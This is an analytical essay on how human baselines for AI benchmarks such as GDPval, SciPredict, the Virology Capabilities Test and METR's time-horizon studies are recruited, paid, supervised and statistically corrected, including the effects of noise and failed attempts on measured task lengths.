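OpenAI selected people largely by occupation and experience for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals needed at least four years in their occupation, and had 14 on average. Their CVs had to show recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. They also had to pass a video interview and a background check, complete training and pass a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues don't list a work-sample test among the screening steps.

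The professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and what they produced served as the human baseline. Others in the same occupation then compared unlabeled human and model work. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested in 2025, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

A reader can understand this result without knowing anything about the screening, because the people belong to familiar occupations, but they aren't typical of those occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate what such experienced people would cost. Requiring management responsibilities might even favour people who have done less hands-on work lately. But each professional supplied a task from work they knew, which should have helped them.

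OpenAI would have found it hard to copy METR's assessment. A program can score most software tasks, but an expert has to judge a legal memo or a sales presentation. The experts who graded the 220 tasks averaged over an hour per comparison and agreed with one another only 71% of the time. A trial graded this way would be less reliable and more expensive than one scored by a program. If each two-hour trial also needed an hour of an expert's time at the same rate, the cost per hire in the earlier example would rise from $1,000 to $1,500.

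Some evaluators ask for both credentials and demonstrated skill. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for AI work, advertised for a *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks*. It asks for at least three years of machine-learning experience and either a top-100 university or a job at a large technology company. Time in a PhD programme counts towards the three years, but undergraduate and master's study doesn't. Candidates then do a work trial with fixed limits on time and computing power, and record their screens throughout. This process should select very capable baseliners, but it excludes self-taught engineers whom METR would accept, and the remaining candidates aren't representative of the profession or of everyone who can do the work.

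### Choosing a screen to fit the claim

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a model with people at reviewing contracts. Thirty licensed lawyers apply, along with ten unlicensed contract managers who do this work every day. The evaluator gives all 40 a qualification task, and ten of the lawyers and five of the managers pass. It then has everyone attempt the benchmark, including those who failed. All the numbers are invented.

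| Group | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 lawyers | 60% | 92% |
| The 15 people who passed | 80% | 95% |
| The model | 70% | – |

To claim that the model is better than a typical practising lawyer, the evaluator should use the first row and check only that each person holds a licence and currently practises. This check excludes the ten managers, however good they are, and keeps the 20 lawyers who failed the qualification task, because clients hire lawyers like them. The evaluator should leave out a practising lawyer only for a reason unrelated to skill, such as not attempting the work. On these numbers, the model does better than the average lawyer, though some lawyers still beat it.

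The claim that the model is better than anyone able to do the task should be tested against the second row. A licence is irrelevant to this claim, and the qualification task is the right screen. Beating the average isn't enough, because "anyone" includes the person who scored 95%. The model scored far below that person, and also below the average of those who passed.

An evaluator who had hired only the people who passed the qualification task could not have filled in the first row. Using the task to label people instead of rejecting them makes both comparisons possible, but the evaluator then has to pay for full attempts by 25 people who are likely to do badly. That expense is hard to justify if the only question is whether anyone can still beat the model, but much easier to justify if the main result will be reported as a comparison with lawyers.

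## Matching people to tasks, paying them and supervising the attempts

After choosing baseliners, the evaluator has to decide who attempts which tasks. This depends partly on domain match, which is how closely a baseliner's field fits the task. Even a very capable person can be a poor baseliner when the match is bad. For example, a lawyer who passed the qualification task on contracts may be no better than a trainee at a tax problem.

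Suppose two machine-learning engineers each take two hours to train a small model to a target score. The evaluator then gives the same task to an excellent security specialist who has never trained a model. If she teaches herself and finishes in eight hours, the geometric mean of the completion times rises from two hours to about 3.2. If she gives up, METR's method excludes her attempt from the task length, which stays at two hours, but the success rate falls from 100% to 67%. Neither change reflects how well machine-learning engineers perform the task.

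### Who chooses the task

The evaluator can assign each task, let baseliners choose, or draw names at random from people in the right field.

| Method | Advantage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator assigns | Uses everything the evaluator knows about each person | The best people get the hardest tasks, which then look easier |
| The baseliner chooses | People know things about their skills that a CV leaves out | People pick tasks they expect to do well, and some tasks get no attempts |
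| Random draw within a field | Skill has no influence on who gets which task | Poor matches remain if the field is broad |

The first bias can be large. Suppose an average engineer takes one hour on an easy task and four hours on a hard one, and the best engineers take half as long on either. An evaluator who saves the best engineers for the hard task will record one hour for the easy task and two for the hard one. The hard task then seems to take twice as long as the easy one instead of four times as long, and a model that solves it gets too little credit.

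METR's recruitment post for its studies of how AI affects programmers' productivity, *Funding open source Jupyter development for up to $150 per hour*, invited maintainers of established open-source projects to work on issues they picked themselves. METR randomised only whether they could use AI. This design suits a study of ordinary work, because participants already know the projects, but it would not suit a human baseline, which needs several people to attempt the same task.

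People can still have some choice over which tasks they complete, even when the evaluator assigns them. METR's contractors could leave a task if they weren't making progress, so those who finished it were partly the people who found it suited them.

A random draw avoids this problem at the start, but its result depends on how broadly the evaluator defines the field. Suppose half of a group of engineers specialise in databases and half in networks. They solve 80% of the tasks in their own specialism and 40% in the other. The average score is 60% if the evaluator draws from the whole group for every task, and 80% if the evaluator draws only from engineers with the matching specialism. An evaluator who assigns tasks by CV and gets the specialism wrong a quarter of the time will record 70%.

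The 60% figure is right for an employer whose engineers take whatever work comes in. To support a claim about specialists, the evaluator should probably sort both people and tasks by specialism, then draw at random within each specialism.

### Scientists working in their own specialisms

Two scientific benchmarks matched people to questions unusually closely, and the people still got low scores.

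*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) asked people and models to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so that the models would not have seen the results in training. One group of experts wrote the questions and a separate group supplied the human baseline. The highest degree was a doctorate for 74.4% of the baseline group, a master's for 17.9% and a bachelor's for 7.7%. These percentages fit a group of 39 people.

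The researchers divided the questions into 33 subdomains, such as catalysis and plant biology, and matched them to people's expertise. The experts got about 20% right, while the 15 models ranged from 14% to 26%. The experts' score is less impressive given that about 40% of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options. Someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10–13%.

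The experts scored 26% in physics, 23% in biology and 9% in chemistry. The chemistry score may be low because the experts were matched less closely than the description suggests. Sehwag and colleagues list "Digital Technologies Applied To Education" among the baseliners' fields for seven of the ten chemistry subdomains, and zoology among the fields for quantum physics. But the list may leave out people's other specialisms, and the chemistry questions were probably harder, since the models also tended to do worst on them.

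These explanations are difficult to separate because each question seems to have had only one human answer. The three scores fit 26 correct answers out of 100, 47 out of 203 and 9 out of 102, and those totals add up to exactly 405 questions. With one answer per question, an evaluator can't tell whether someone answered wrongly because the question was hard or because they were badly matched to it.

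The experts' knowledge was easier to see when they rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on the most feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave. An evaluator who recorded only overall scores would have concluded that experts and models were about equally good, and missed a large difference in how far a researcher could rely on their predictions.

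The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs, such as why an experiment failed or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each virologist answered questions tailored to the areas they had named as their strongest. With internet access, they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

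Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because each virologist saw only some of the questions. The virologists' scores aren't comparable with one another either, since one person's set may have been harder than another's. SecureBio therefore compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. Any evaluator who tailors questions to people should compare scores this way.

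The virologists scored low in large part because of how the test was made. Its creators removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Each official answer is also one that a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying what their colleagues would agree on. Models consistently disagreed with a few of the official answers, so some of those may be wrong.

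Unlike GPQA, neither benchmark tested similar people outside their specialisms, so neither shows how much the matching helped. A virologist who scored 22% in her own area might have scored 10% elsewhere. But the results do show that a doctorate in the right field doesn't guarantee a high score. A model described as "better than experts in their own field" may have outscored people who got four out of five questions wrong.

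### What METR's bonuses reward

METR's advertisement for contractors offered bonuses on top of the $100 an hour. A baseliner who completes a task gets an extra $50 for each hour that baseliners take on average, and the fastest to complete it gets another $100 for each of those hours. On a task that averages four hours, a baseliner who works for four hours would earn $400, plus $200 if they complete it and another $400 if they are the fastest.

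| What happens on the task | Time | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up early | 1 hour | $100 | $100 |
| Works to the limit and fails | 8 hours | $800 | $100 |
| Succeeds, but not fastest | 6 hours | $800 | $133 |
| Succeeds and is fastest | 3 hours | $900 | $300 |

The payment scheme rewards success and speed. It also rewards people for giving up on tasks where they are unlikely to earn a bonus, because the hourly rate is the same for every task and only the bonuses make one task more attractive than another.

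Suppose a baseliner has spent three hours on a four-hour task that someone else has already finished faster. She thinks she has a 20% chance of finishing in the next three hours. Her expected bonus is 20% of $200, or $40, which is about $13 for each extra hour. On another available four-hour task, she has a 60% chance of success and a 30% chance of being fastest. Her expected bonus there is $120 for success plus $120 for being fastest, or $60 an hour, so she should switch tasks.

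Guessing can pay even better. If she has a one-in-four chance of guessing the answer to a new task after half an hour, and would almost certainly be the fastest if she were right, she can expect to earn about a quarter of $600, or $150, for that half hour.

Kwa and colleagues explain that the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early because METR wanted as many successful attempts as possible. This was sensible for that purpose, since a stuck contractor costs $100 an hour and may never produce a usable time. But it makes many of the recorded failures poor evidence of what the baseliners could have done.

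An evaluator who wants failures to be informative could withhold the next task until the contractor has spent a minimum time on the current one. This would remove most of the reason to leave early, though some people would wait out the time without trying very hard. METR avoided the problem on RE-Bench by giving everyone a fixed eight hours. Under the advertised terms, the speed bonus goes to the highest scorer when a task has a continuous score, so contractors earn nothing extra by finishing early.

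### When the reported hours set the pay

METR also paid outsiders to write tasks, which created a different incentive. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR required the contributor to recruit and manage a tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours.

From February 2024, METR's *Bounty* offered task authors a base price of three times the estimated cost of having a person do the task. At $100 an hour, a task estimated to take an engineer ten hours would earn its author $3,000, and each extra hour in the estimate would add $300.

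The contributor insists that both of them were honest but was uneasy that METR relied on their honesty. No baseliner completed the task, so METR probably based its estimate of the task's length mainly on the tester's report. The estimates also look strange, because METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one.

One contributor's experience can't show that anyone exaggerated. To check whether the tasks with estimated lengths affected METR's results, the contributor also repeated the analysis with only the tasks that had baselines and found almost no change. METR may have adjusted the estimates well, or most of the tasks with estimated lengths may have been so hard that no model solved them, so their exact length hardly mattered. The contributor warns that it may start to matter as models improve.

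Two METR researchers replied, mostly to a separate criticism that the tasks may have leaked into training data, and neither directly addressed the complaint about pay. One wrote that METR would have liked a baseline for every task but had already spent over $150,000 on baselines, plus more on the bounty and the software. The other said that METR was more confident in the exponential trend than in the exact horizons.

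Spread over the 2,529 hours in the paper, the total of more than $150,000 comes to at least $59 an hour, a useful figure for anyone planning a baseline. An evaluator with a similar budget could remove the incentive at little cost by hiring the testers directly and agreeing on a price with the task's author before anyone times the task.

### Supervising the attempts

METR's contractors work in Vivaria, the same software platform the AI agents use. METR records their screens and audio and reviews the recordings by hand to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues excluded attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

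Screen recordings can't catch a baseliner who consults a chatbot on a phone. METR also lets people take breaks whenever they want and stops the clock when they do, so someone who works out the solution during a walk will look faster than someone who does the same thinking at the keyboard. Forbidding breaks on an eight-hour task would be worse, but the evaluator can at least record how many breaks each person takes and how long they last.

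The recordings also show that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Unfamiliar instructions therefore make short tasks look much longer but hardly affect long ones. Five extra minutes would double the measured length of a five-minute task but add only about 2% to a four-hour one.

An evaluator can reduce this error by giving everyone a practice task first, so that they know how to submit. For its shortest tasks, METR started the clock only after people had read the general instructions and stopped it as soon as they chose an answer. This timing is harder on longer tasks, where understanding the problem is often part of the work.

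Using the same environment for people and AI makes the comparison fairer in one sense, since both get the same files and the same test. But a professional who has to give up her usual editor and shortcuts may be slower than she would be at work, and a model doesn't have this disadvantage. Practice in the test environment would help here too.

### Finding people who will work without AI

Software engineers have become less willing to work without large language models, which METR's contractors aren't allowed to use.

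METR (2026) described the problem in a February update on its productivity studies. The first study, in early 2025, had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. Each developer submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

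More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some also abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

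The second study's results suggest that AI was saving time. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so this can't all be attributed to attachment to AI. METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the lower pay contributed. Because both changed at once, the study can't separate their effects.

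The findings may also exaggerate the problem for human baselines. Developers in the study had to give up AI on their own projects, where delays had consequences for them. Baseliners give it up for a few hours on a task that matters to nobody else, and METR advertised $100 an hour plus bonuses for that work. Still, the engineers who refuse are unlikely to be a random group. They may be the ones who rely on AI most and might also be slow without it, in which case losing them would make the baseline look stronger. But losing them would make it look weaker if they are the most productive engineers. Nobody seems to know which effect is larger.

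METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It might also go back to giving developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from withholding tasks but wouldn't persuade those who refuse to take part. It could also have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. METR expects this to reduce bias in which tasks are included but increase bias in which developers take part, because those in the group without AI would have to give it up completely.

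### What changes when baseliners can use AI

An evaluator could solve the recruitment problem by dropping the ban on AI tools, but the baseline would then measure a person working with a particular tool.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks alone and an engineer solves 50% alone. If their failures are unrelated and she can always recognise a correct solution, they could solve 80% together. The model is better than the unaided engineer but well below the assisted one. An employer deciding whether engineers still add anything to the AI needs the 80% figure. The 50% figure is the right comparison for a claim that the model matches human ability, because much of the 80% is the AI's work.

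In METR's data, HCAST baseliners worked without AI, but RE-Bench baseliners could use it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that AI use may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench, and therefore the score a model has to reach. Only seven of the roughly 170 tasks come from RE-Bench, which limits the effect on the overall results, but at eight hours each they are among the longest.

The effect on time could be much greater. The developer who spoke of two hours with AI and 20 without described a tenfold difference. If AI shortened every task that much, METR's equation would give every model a horizon one-tenth as long. The trend could also change, because AI tools keep improving. If a model's horizon in unaided human hours quadrupled in a year while assisted engineers became twice as fast, an evaluator who timed assisted engineers each year would see it only double.

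Time is also harder to measure when people use AI. Some of METR's developers worked on unrelated tasks while an agent was running and struggled to say how long each task had taken. The finished work can also differ in quality, for example in how many tests or how much documentation a developer adds, and an automatic pass-or-fail score may miss this.

The evaluator should at least state whether baseliners may use AI. According to an advertisement on aitrainer.work, machine-learning baseliners will work with their "preferred tools and workflow", which for many engineers now includes an AI agent. If the evaluator does allow AI, everyone should use the same model and version, so that the advantage of a better subscription isn't mistaken for engineering skill.

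## Measuring the error that imperfect matching leaves

Even when evaluators match people to tasks carefully, some of the times they record will be far from what a suitable person would need. Extra attempts reduce only some kinds of error, so the source of the error matters as well as its size.

### The parts of a completion time

A simple model splits the logarithm of each recorded time into four parts:

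log t = d + s + f + e

Here d is the difficulty of the task, s is how slow the person generally is, f is the fit between the person and the task, and e is chance. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying times. Suppose a task would take a typical suitable person two hours. One baseliner is generally 20% slower, her unfamiliarity with the field doubles her time, and a lucky guess then cuts it by a quarter. She finishes in 2 × 1.2 × 2 × 0.75 = 3.6 hours, and the evaluator sees only that final time, not the separate factors.

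A second person's attempt doesn't help much. If that person finishes in 1.2 hours, the evaluator learns that two people can differ by a factor of three on this task, but can't tell from the two times whether the second person is faster in general, knows the field better or was luckier.

To estimate general speed, the evaluator needs each person to attempt several of the same tasks. Suppose Ana takes one and two hours on two web-programming tasks and four hours on a security task, while Ben takes two, four and two hours on the same tasks. Ben looks half as fast as Ana on either web task and twice as fast on the security task. Their geometric means over all three tasks are 2 hours for Ana and 2.5 for Ben, so their general speed is fairly similar, and most of the differences on individual tasks come from fit or chance.

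Separating fit from chance is harder, because the same person would have to do the same task twice, and the second time they would remember the solution. A reasonable substitute is to give people two very similar tasks. If Ana is also slow on a second security task, poor fit is the more likely explanation. METR already groups its tasks into families of up to 20 similar ones, so it could do this without writing new tasks.

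The existing HCAST data are too sparse to separate the parts of the error. Witkin notes that 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, about four each, and many failed. Separating the parts matters because each has a different remedy. Better matching reduces the error from fit, and more attempts reduce the error from chance, but if the whole pool is unusually slow, the evaluator has to recruit other people.

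### How noisy METR's task lengths are

In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated the total error without breaking it down by source. For tasks that more than one baseliner had completed, it measured how far each time was from the task's geometric mean. The errors were roughly log-normal, with a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms. METR then compared researchers' estimates with baseliners' times on tasks that had both, and got a standard deviation of 1.05.

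If errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of n times divides the standard deviation by √n. About 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so 80% of task lengths should be within this factor of the true length:

factor = exp(1.28 × σ/√n)

| Basis for the task length | Standard deviation (log scale) | 80% fall within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 |
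| Two | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Three | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Ten | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| A researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

METR rounds the figure for one attempt to 3 and the figure for an estimate to 4. If a task really takes four hours, a single attempt would usually take between 1.5 and 11 hours, and the average of three attempts would usually be between 2.2 and 7.1 hours.

A researcher's estimate contains about half as much information as an attempt, which is quite good given how little it costs. METR ignores the estimate once it has a successful attempt, but it could average the two on the log scale, giving the attempt almost twice the weight of the estimate. If their errors are independent, this would narrow the 80% range from a factor of 2.7 to about 2.2.

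The weak point is the assumption that the baseliners' errors are independent. METR used the average of their times as the true length, so the 0.78 doesn't include any error they all share. If three contractors each took about 90 minutes over a fix that takes a maintainer five minutes, their times would agree closely, but the average would still be 18 times the maintainer's. METR measured a slowdown of 5 to 18 times on its own code, which is an error of this kind for anyone who wants to know how long maintainers take.

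The figure of 1.05 also comes from tasks that someone had completed. METR relies on estimates mostly for tasks that nobody completed or attempted, and researchers may be worse at judging those. But if the 1.05 still includes the noise in the baseliners' times, the estimates are more accurate than the figure suggests.

### How noise lengthens the best models' horizons

Random errors don't entirely cancel out, even over more than 200 tasks, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be too long than too short. For example, a task with a recorded length of 20 hours could be a 12-hour task whose baseliner was slow, or a 33-hour task whose baseliner was fast by the same factor. The first explanation is more likely because METR's collection has more tasks around 12 hours than around 33 (none of its tasks had a recorded length above 30 hours at the time).

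Noise also flattens the curve that relates task length to a model's success rate, because the model does well on short tasks mislabelled as long and badly on long tasks mislabelled as short. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of three-hour tasks and the true slope of its curve is 1. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then 7 hours, and its 80% horizon is 1.75 hours. If noise lowers the slope to 0.8 and leaves the 70% unchanged, the 50% horizon rises to about 8.7 hours and the 80% horizon falls to about 1.5 hours. Models whose horizons are close to the longest tasks in the test suite are the most affected, because there are few longer tasks to show where their success rates really drop.

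METR tried two ways to measure the effect. The first, capping every task length at eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so extreme overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths can't fully explain their results.

The second method, known as SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), starts from the fact that an analyst can't remove noise from data but can add more of it. METR multiplied the task lengths by further random errors of the kind it had measured, using larger errors for researchers' estimates and smaller ones for tasks with several attempts. For each level of added noise, it created 200 versions of the data and recalculated the horizons. It then fitted this curve to the results:

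horizon with added noise / original horizon = exp(bλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the noise already in the data, and b is how strongly the horizon responds to added noise. When λ is 1, the total noise has twice its original variance. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates the curve to data with no noise, so the corrected horizon is the original horizon multiplied by exp(−b).

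For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, the correction reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 36%. METR estimates that correcting for noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything between 0% and 60%. That range would put Opus 4.6's corrected horizon between 4.8 and 12 hours. The same correction would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%. Noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

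The uncertainty is so wide because the method extrapolates beyond any data METR has. When METR added as much noise as it believed the data already contained, the 95% range for the change in Opus 4.6's horizon ran from zero to an increase of 150%.

Different curves agreed better after the correction, which is somewhat reassuring. METR tried five curves relating task length to success. One gave no corrected 50% horizon for Opus 4.6, because with added noise it sometimes never crossed 50%. The other four gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. But using only the tasks that METR keeps private lowered all four estimates by roughly two hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than noise in their lengths.

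SIMEX can correct only for the error the analyst specifies. If every baseliner took twice as long as the target population would, and the analyst doesn't model this, the corrected horizon is still twice as long as it should be.

### Times from successful attempts only

METR's task lengths are also biased in the opposite direction, because METR drops failed attempts. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this. Baseliners mostly had to stop after eight hours, so if people's times are spread evenly between 1 and 10 hours on one task and between 1 and 100 hours on another, the successful attempts at both will fall between 1 and 8 hours. The two tasks will appear about equally long, although the second will have many more failures.

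METR's figure for noise gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. Suppose completion times are log-normal with a standard deviation of 0.78, everyone works until they finish or reach eight hours, and the evaluator averages only the successes.

| True task length | Share who finish within eight hours | Recorded task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | almost 100% | 1.0 hours |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
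| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

A 16-hour task looks only about five times as long as a one-hour task. METR's data are less distorted than this because METR uses researchers' estimates for most of its longest tasks, but the problem in the middle rows is probably real. METR's figure of 0.78 comes only from successes, so the true spread of times may be wider and the bias larger.

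Survival analysis would use the failures. Instead of averaging the successes, the evaluator finds the task length that makes all the results together most probable:

log-likelihood = Σ log f(tᵢ) over successes + Σ log S(tⱼ) over failures

In this formula, f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t, and S(t) is the probability of needing longer than t. Someone who finishes in two hours contributes f(2), and someone who gives up after six hours contributes S(6).

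In the earlier example, two people finish a task in 1 and 2 hours and a third gives up after 6. METR's method gives a task length of 1.4 hours, while survival analysis, with the same standard deviation of 0.78, gives 2.6 hours. If the third person had finished in 8 hours, the ordinary geometric mean would have been 2.5 hours, so survival analysis recovers almost all of the information that METR's rule discards.

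Survival analysis works well here because the example fits its assumptions. It normally assumes that people who stop at six hours would have needed about as long as others who were still working at that point. This is reasonable for someone who stops because of an appointment, but someone who stops because they have made no progress would probably have needed much longer, and the method would still make the task look too short. A person who submits a wrong answer after half an hour fits the assumption even less well, since nobody knows whether they would have reached the right one. Failures by people outside their field raise a different problem. Including them makes the task look longer, but they aren't evidence about how long a suitable person would take.

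The January note for METR acknowledges that survival analysis would increase measured task lengths. METR's March analysis lists accounting for failures as a reasonable change it had not made. Its estimated 30% correction therefore addresses an error that overstates the best models' capabilities, but not one that understates them.

The number of failures is slightly unclear. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes in two places, but out of 558 attempts in the main text (51%) and about 460 in an appendix (62%). The main text counts attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, while the appendix describes only the HCAST tasks that the paper used. Much of the gap could therefore be RE-Bench attempts, in which people spent a fixed eight hours getting the best score they could and had no target to reach. The original RE-Bench study reported 71 attempts, which would explain most of the difference of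 about 100. Kwa and colleagues do not confirm this, but if this explanation is right, 62% is the better estimate of how often people reached the target on HCAST.

### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues expected the baseliners to have a 50% horizon of eight hours, reasoning that a person given eight hours should succeed half the time on eight-hour tasks. The baseliners' actual horizon was about 1.5 hours.

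Part of the shortfall would exist even if every baseliner had worked to the limit. In the table above, half of the people finish the eight-hour task, but its recorded length is 4.3 hours because only the faster half count. The baseliners' horizon on recorded lengths would therefore be about 4.3 hours. The remaining gap between 4.3 and 1.5 hours must come from giving up early, poor matching and other problems.

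Kwa and colleagues write that a human horizon of 1.5 hours would imply that the best models will surpass people in under seven months. But their paper also gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, so by this measure a model had already surpassed them. Few people would accept that conclusion about software engineering in early 2025, which is a good reason not to interpret 1.5 hours as the limit of human ability.

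*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the human success rates are more useful than METR thinks. People also succeed less often as tasks get longer, so requiring a model to succeed half the time at every length holds it to a standard that the baseliners often missed. The post instead compares the model's success rate with people's at each length, and concludes that AI would reach human level in roughly 2026–2027.

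The horizon on this measure is the task length at which the two success curves cross, and it depends heavily on the quality of the human data. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which discusses the same argument, calculates that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks. METR's usual method gave the same model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

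When two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either can move their crossing point a long way, which would explain how one method could produce both 36 minutes and the number in that title. The estimated date for human-level performance moves much less, from early 2026 to late 2026. Still, a comparison this sensitive is only as reliable as the evidence on how hard people tried, and METR designed its payments to get times from successful attempts, not to measure how often people can succeed.

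### Random error and shared error

A shared error affects many tasks in the same direction, so collecting more attempts from the same pool won't remove it. Its effect on the trend depends on whether it is the same size for short and long tasks.

Suppose the best models' true time horizon grows from one hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings. The people the evaluator recruits may be slower than the target population by a different factor at each task length.

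| Slowdown on one-hour tasks | Slowdown on 16-hour tasks | Recorded lengths | Doublings recorded | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2× | 2 and 32 hours | 4 | Correct |
| 1× | 2× | 1 and 32 hours | 5 | A fifth too short |
| 2× | 1× | 2 and 16 hours | 3 | A third too long |

In the first row, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is correct. In the second row, horizons appear to double five times in the time they really double four times. If the true doubling time is 150 days, the evaluator reports 120 days.

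The second row could arise if long tasks need more specialised knowledge and the pool has too few specialists. The third could arise if baseliners lose a fixed amount of time getting familiar with each task. For example, an extra 80 minutes on every task would turn one hour and 16 hours into 2 hours 20 minutes and 17 hours 20 minutes, making the measured doubling time 38% too long.

Both mechanisms are plausible, and an evaluator could find out which is stronger by paying a few well-matched specialists to repeat some short tasks and some long ones. If the ratio of the specialists' times to the original baseliners' times is about the same for short and long tasks, this error doesn't affect the trend, even if the times themselves differ.

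### The dispute over METR's baselines

Witkin doesn't think the trend is safe. He objects that METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks and had times from only about three successful attempts per task, many by the same people. He also argues that the errors differ between tasks. Engineers working outside their speciality may be especially slow on long tasks, so using a random sample of engineers would reduce the measured times for those tasks most, and AI progress would look slower. The second row of the table shows this case.

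The direction is hard to confirm. METR's small comparison on SWE-bench Verified suggested the opposite pattern, with contractors far slower than the estimates on short issues and only about 10% slower on long ones. But that comparison was about knowing a codebase, while Witkin's argument is mainly about knowing a field, so both could be right.

His argument that hourly pay made it profitable for the average baseliner to work slowly is weaker. Under the terms METR advertised, someone who stretches a successful attempt at a four-hour task from six hours to eight raises their total pay from $800 to $1,000, but their hourly pay falls from $133 to $125. Working slowly makes sense only if they have no other task to move on to. That may have been true for some people, and METR can't easily tell which.

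Witkin also correctly points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out the error in human times, as METR's March analysis acknowledges. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and the models' runs, while holding the length of each task fixed. But Witkin goes too far in claiming that nobody could calculate proper intervals for the baselines. An analyst could resample people instead of attempts, to account for one person doing several tasks. The resulting intervals would describe the uncertainty for people like those METR hired. They wouldn't correct for the absence of other kinds of people, which is the more important half of his objection.

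METR's main reply is that random errors in task lengths hardly affect the long-run trend. In each of 10,000 runs, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor, based on the actual spread of baseliners' times, and recalculated when AI would reach a one-month horizon. According to the January note for METR, the noise had minimal impact.

This reply is convincing about the years from 2019 to 2025, but much less so about whether progress has recently sped up. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, horizons doubled 11.7 times. If o3's horizon were 30% shorter, there would have been 11.2 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 5% longer. The same kind of error matters much more over a shorter period. The horizon grew from two hours for an older model to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 2.6 doublings. If only the Opus 4.6 figure needs correcting, to 7 hours 38 minutes,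 there were 1.9 doublings and the doubling time is a third longer.

Kwa and colleagues also tested more directly how the baseliners' ability affected their results. They repeated the analysis using only baseliners whose skills they were very confident in, then using only the best successful time for each task, and then only the worst. They describe their results as largely robust to changes like these. This is a fair answer to the objection that the results depend on a few slow people, but all the baseliners still came from METR's pool, and the best-and-worst comparison left out tasks that fewer than two people completed successfully.

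The HCAST task contributor's critical reanalysis supports METR on the trend. With or without the tasks whose lengths were only estimated, it predicted AI with a one-month horizon before 2030, or before 2028 when it used only models since GPT-4o.

In the discussion that followed, the contributor described how this agreement could break down. Tasks with baselines tend to be the easier ones, and counting only successful attempts makes them look shorter than they are. The harder tasks have estimated lengths, which may be too long. Together, the two errors would make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a four-hour task has a recorded length of 3.1 hours, as in the earlier table, and researchers estimate that a 16-hour task takes 24 hours. The true lengths are two doublings apart and the recorded ones almost three, so the measured doubling time would be about a third too short. The errors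 hardly mattered as long as the best models still failed most of the tasks with estimated lengths.

### The longest tasks

The error left by imperfect matching matters more now. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and the other 26 had estimates.

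If the 26 errors were independent, they would largely cancel. With a standard deviation of 1.05 each, their average would usually be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth. But a small group of researchers working in the same organisation could easily share a habit of guessing too high or too low, and then averaging 26 guesses would be no better than making one. METR researcher Tom Cunningham pointed out this risk, which underlies the doubts about the 2025 speed-up in the January note for METR.

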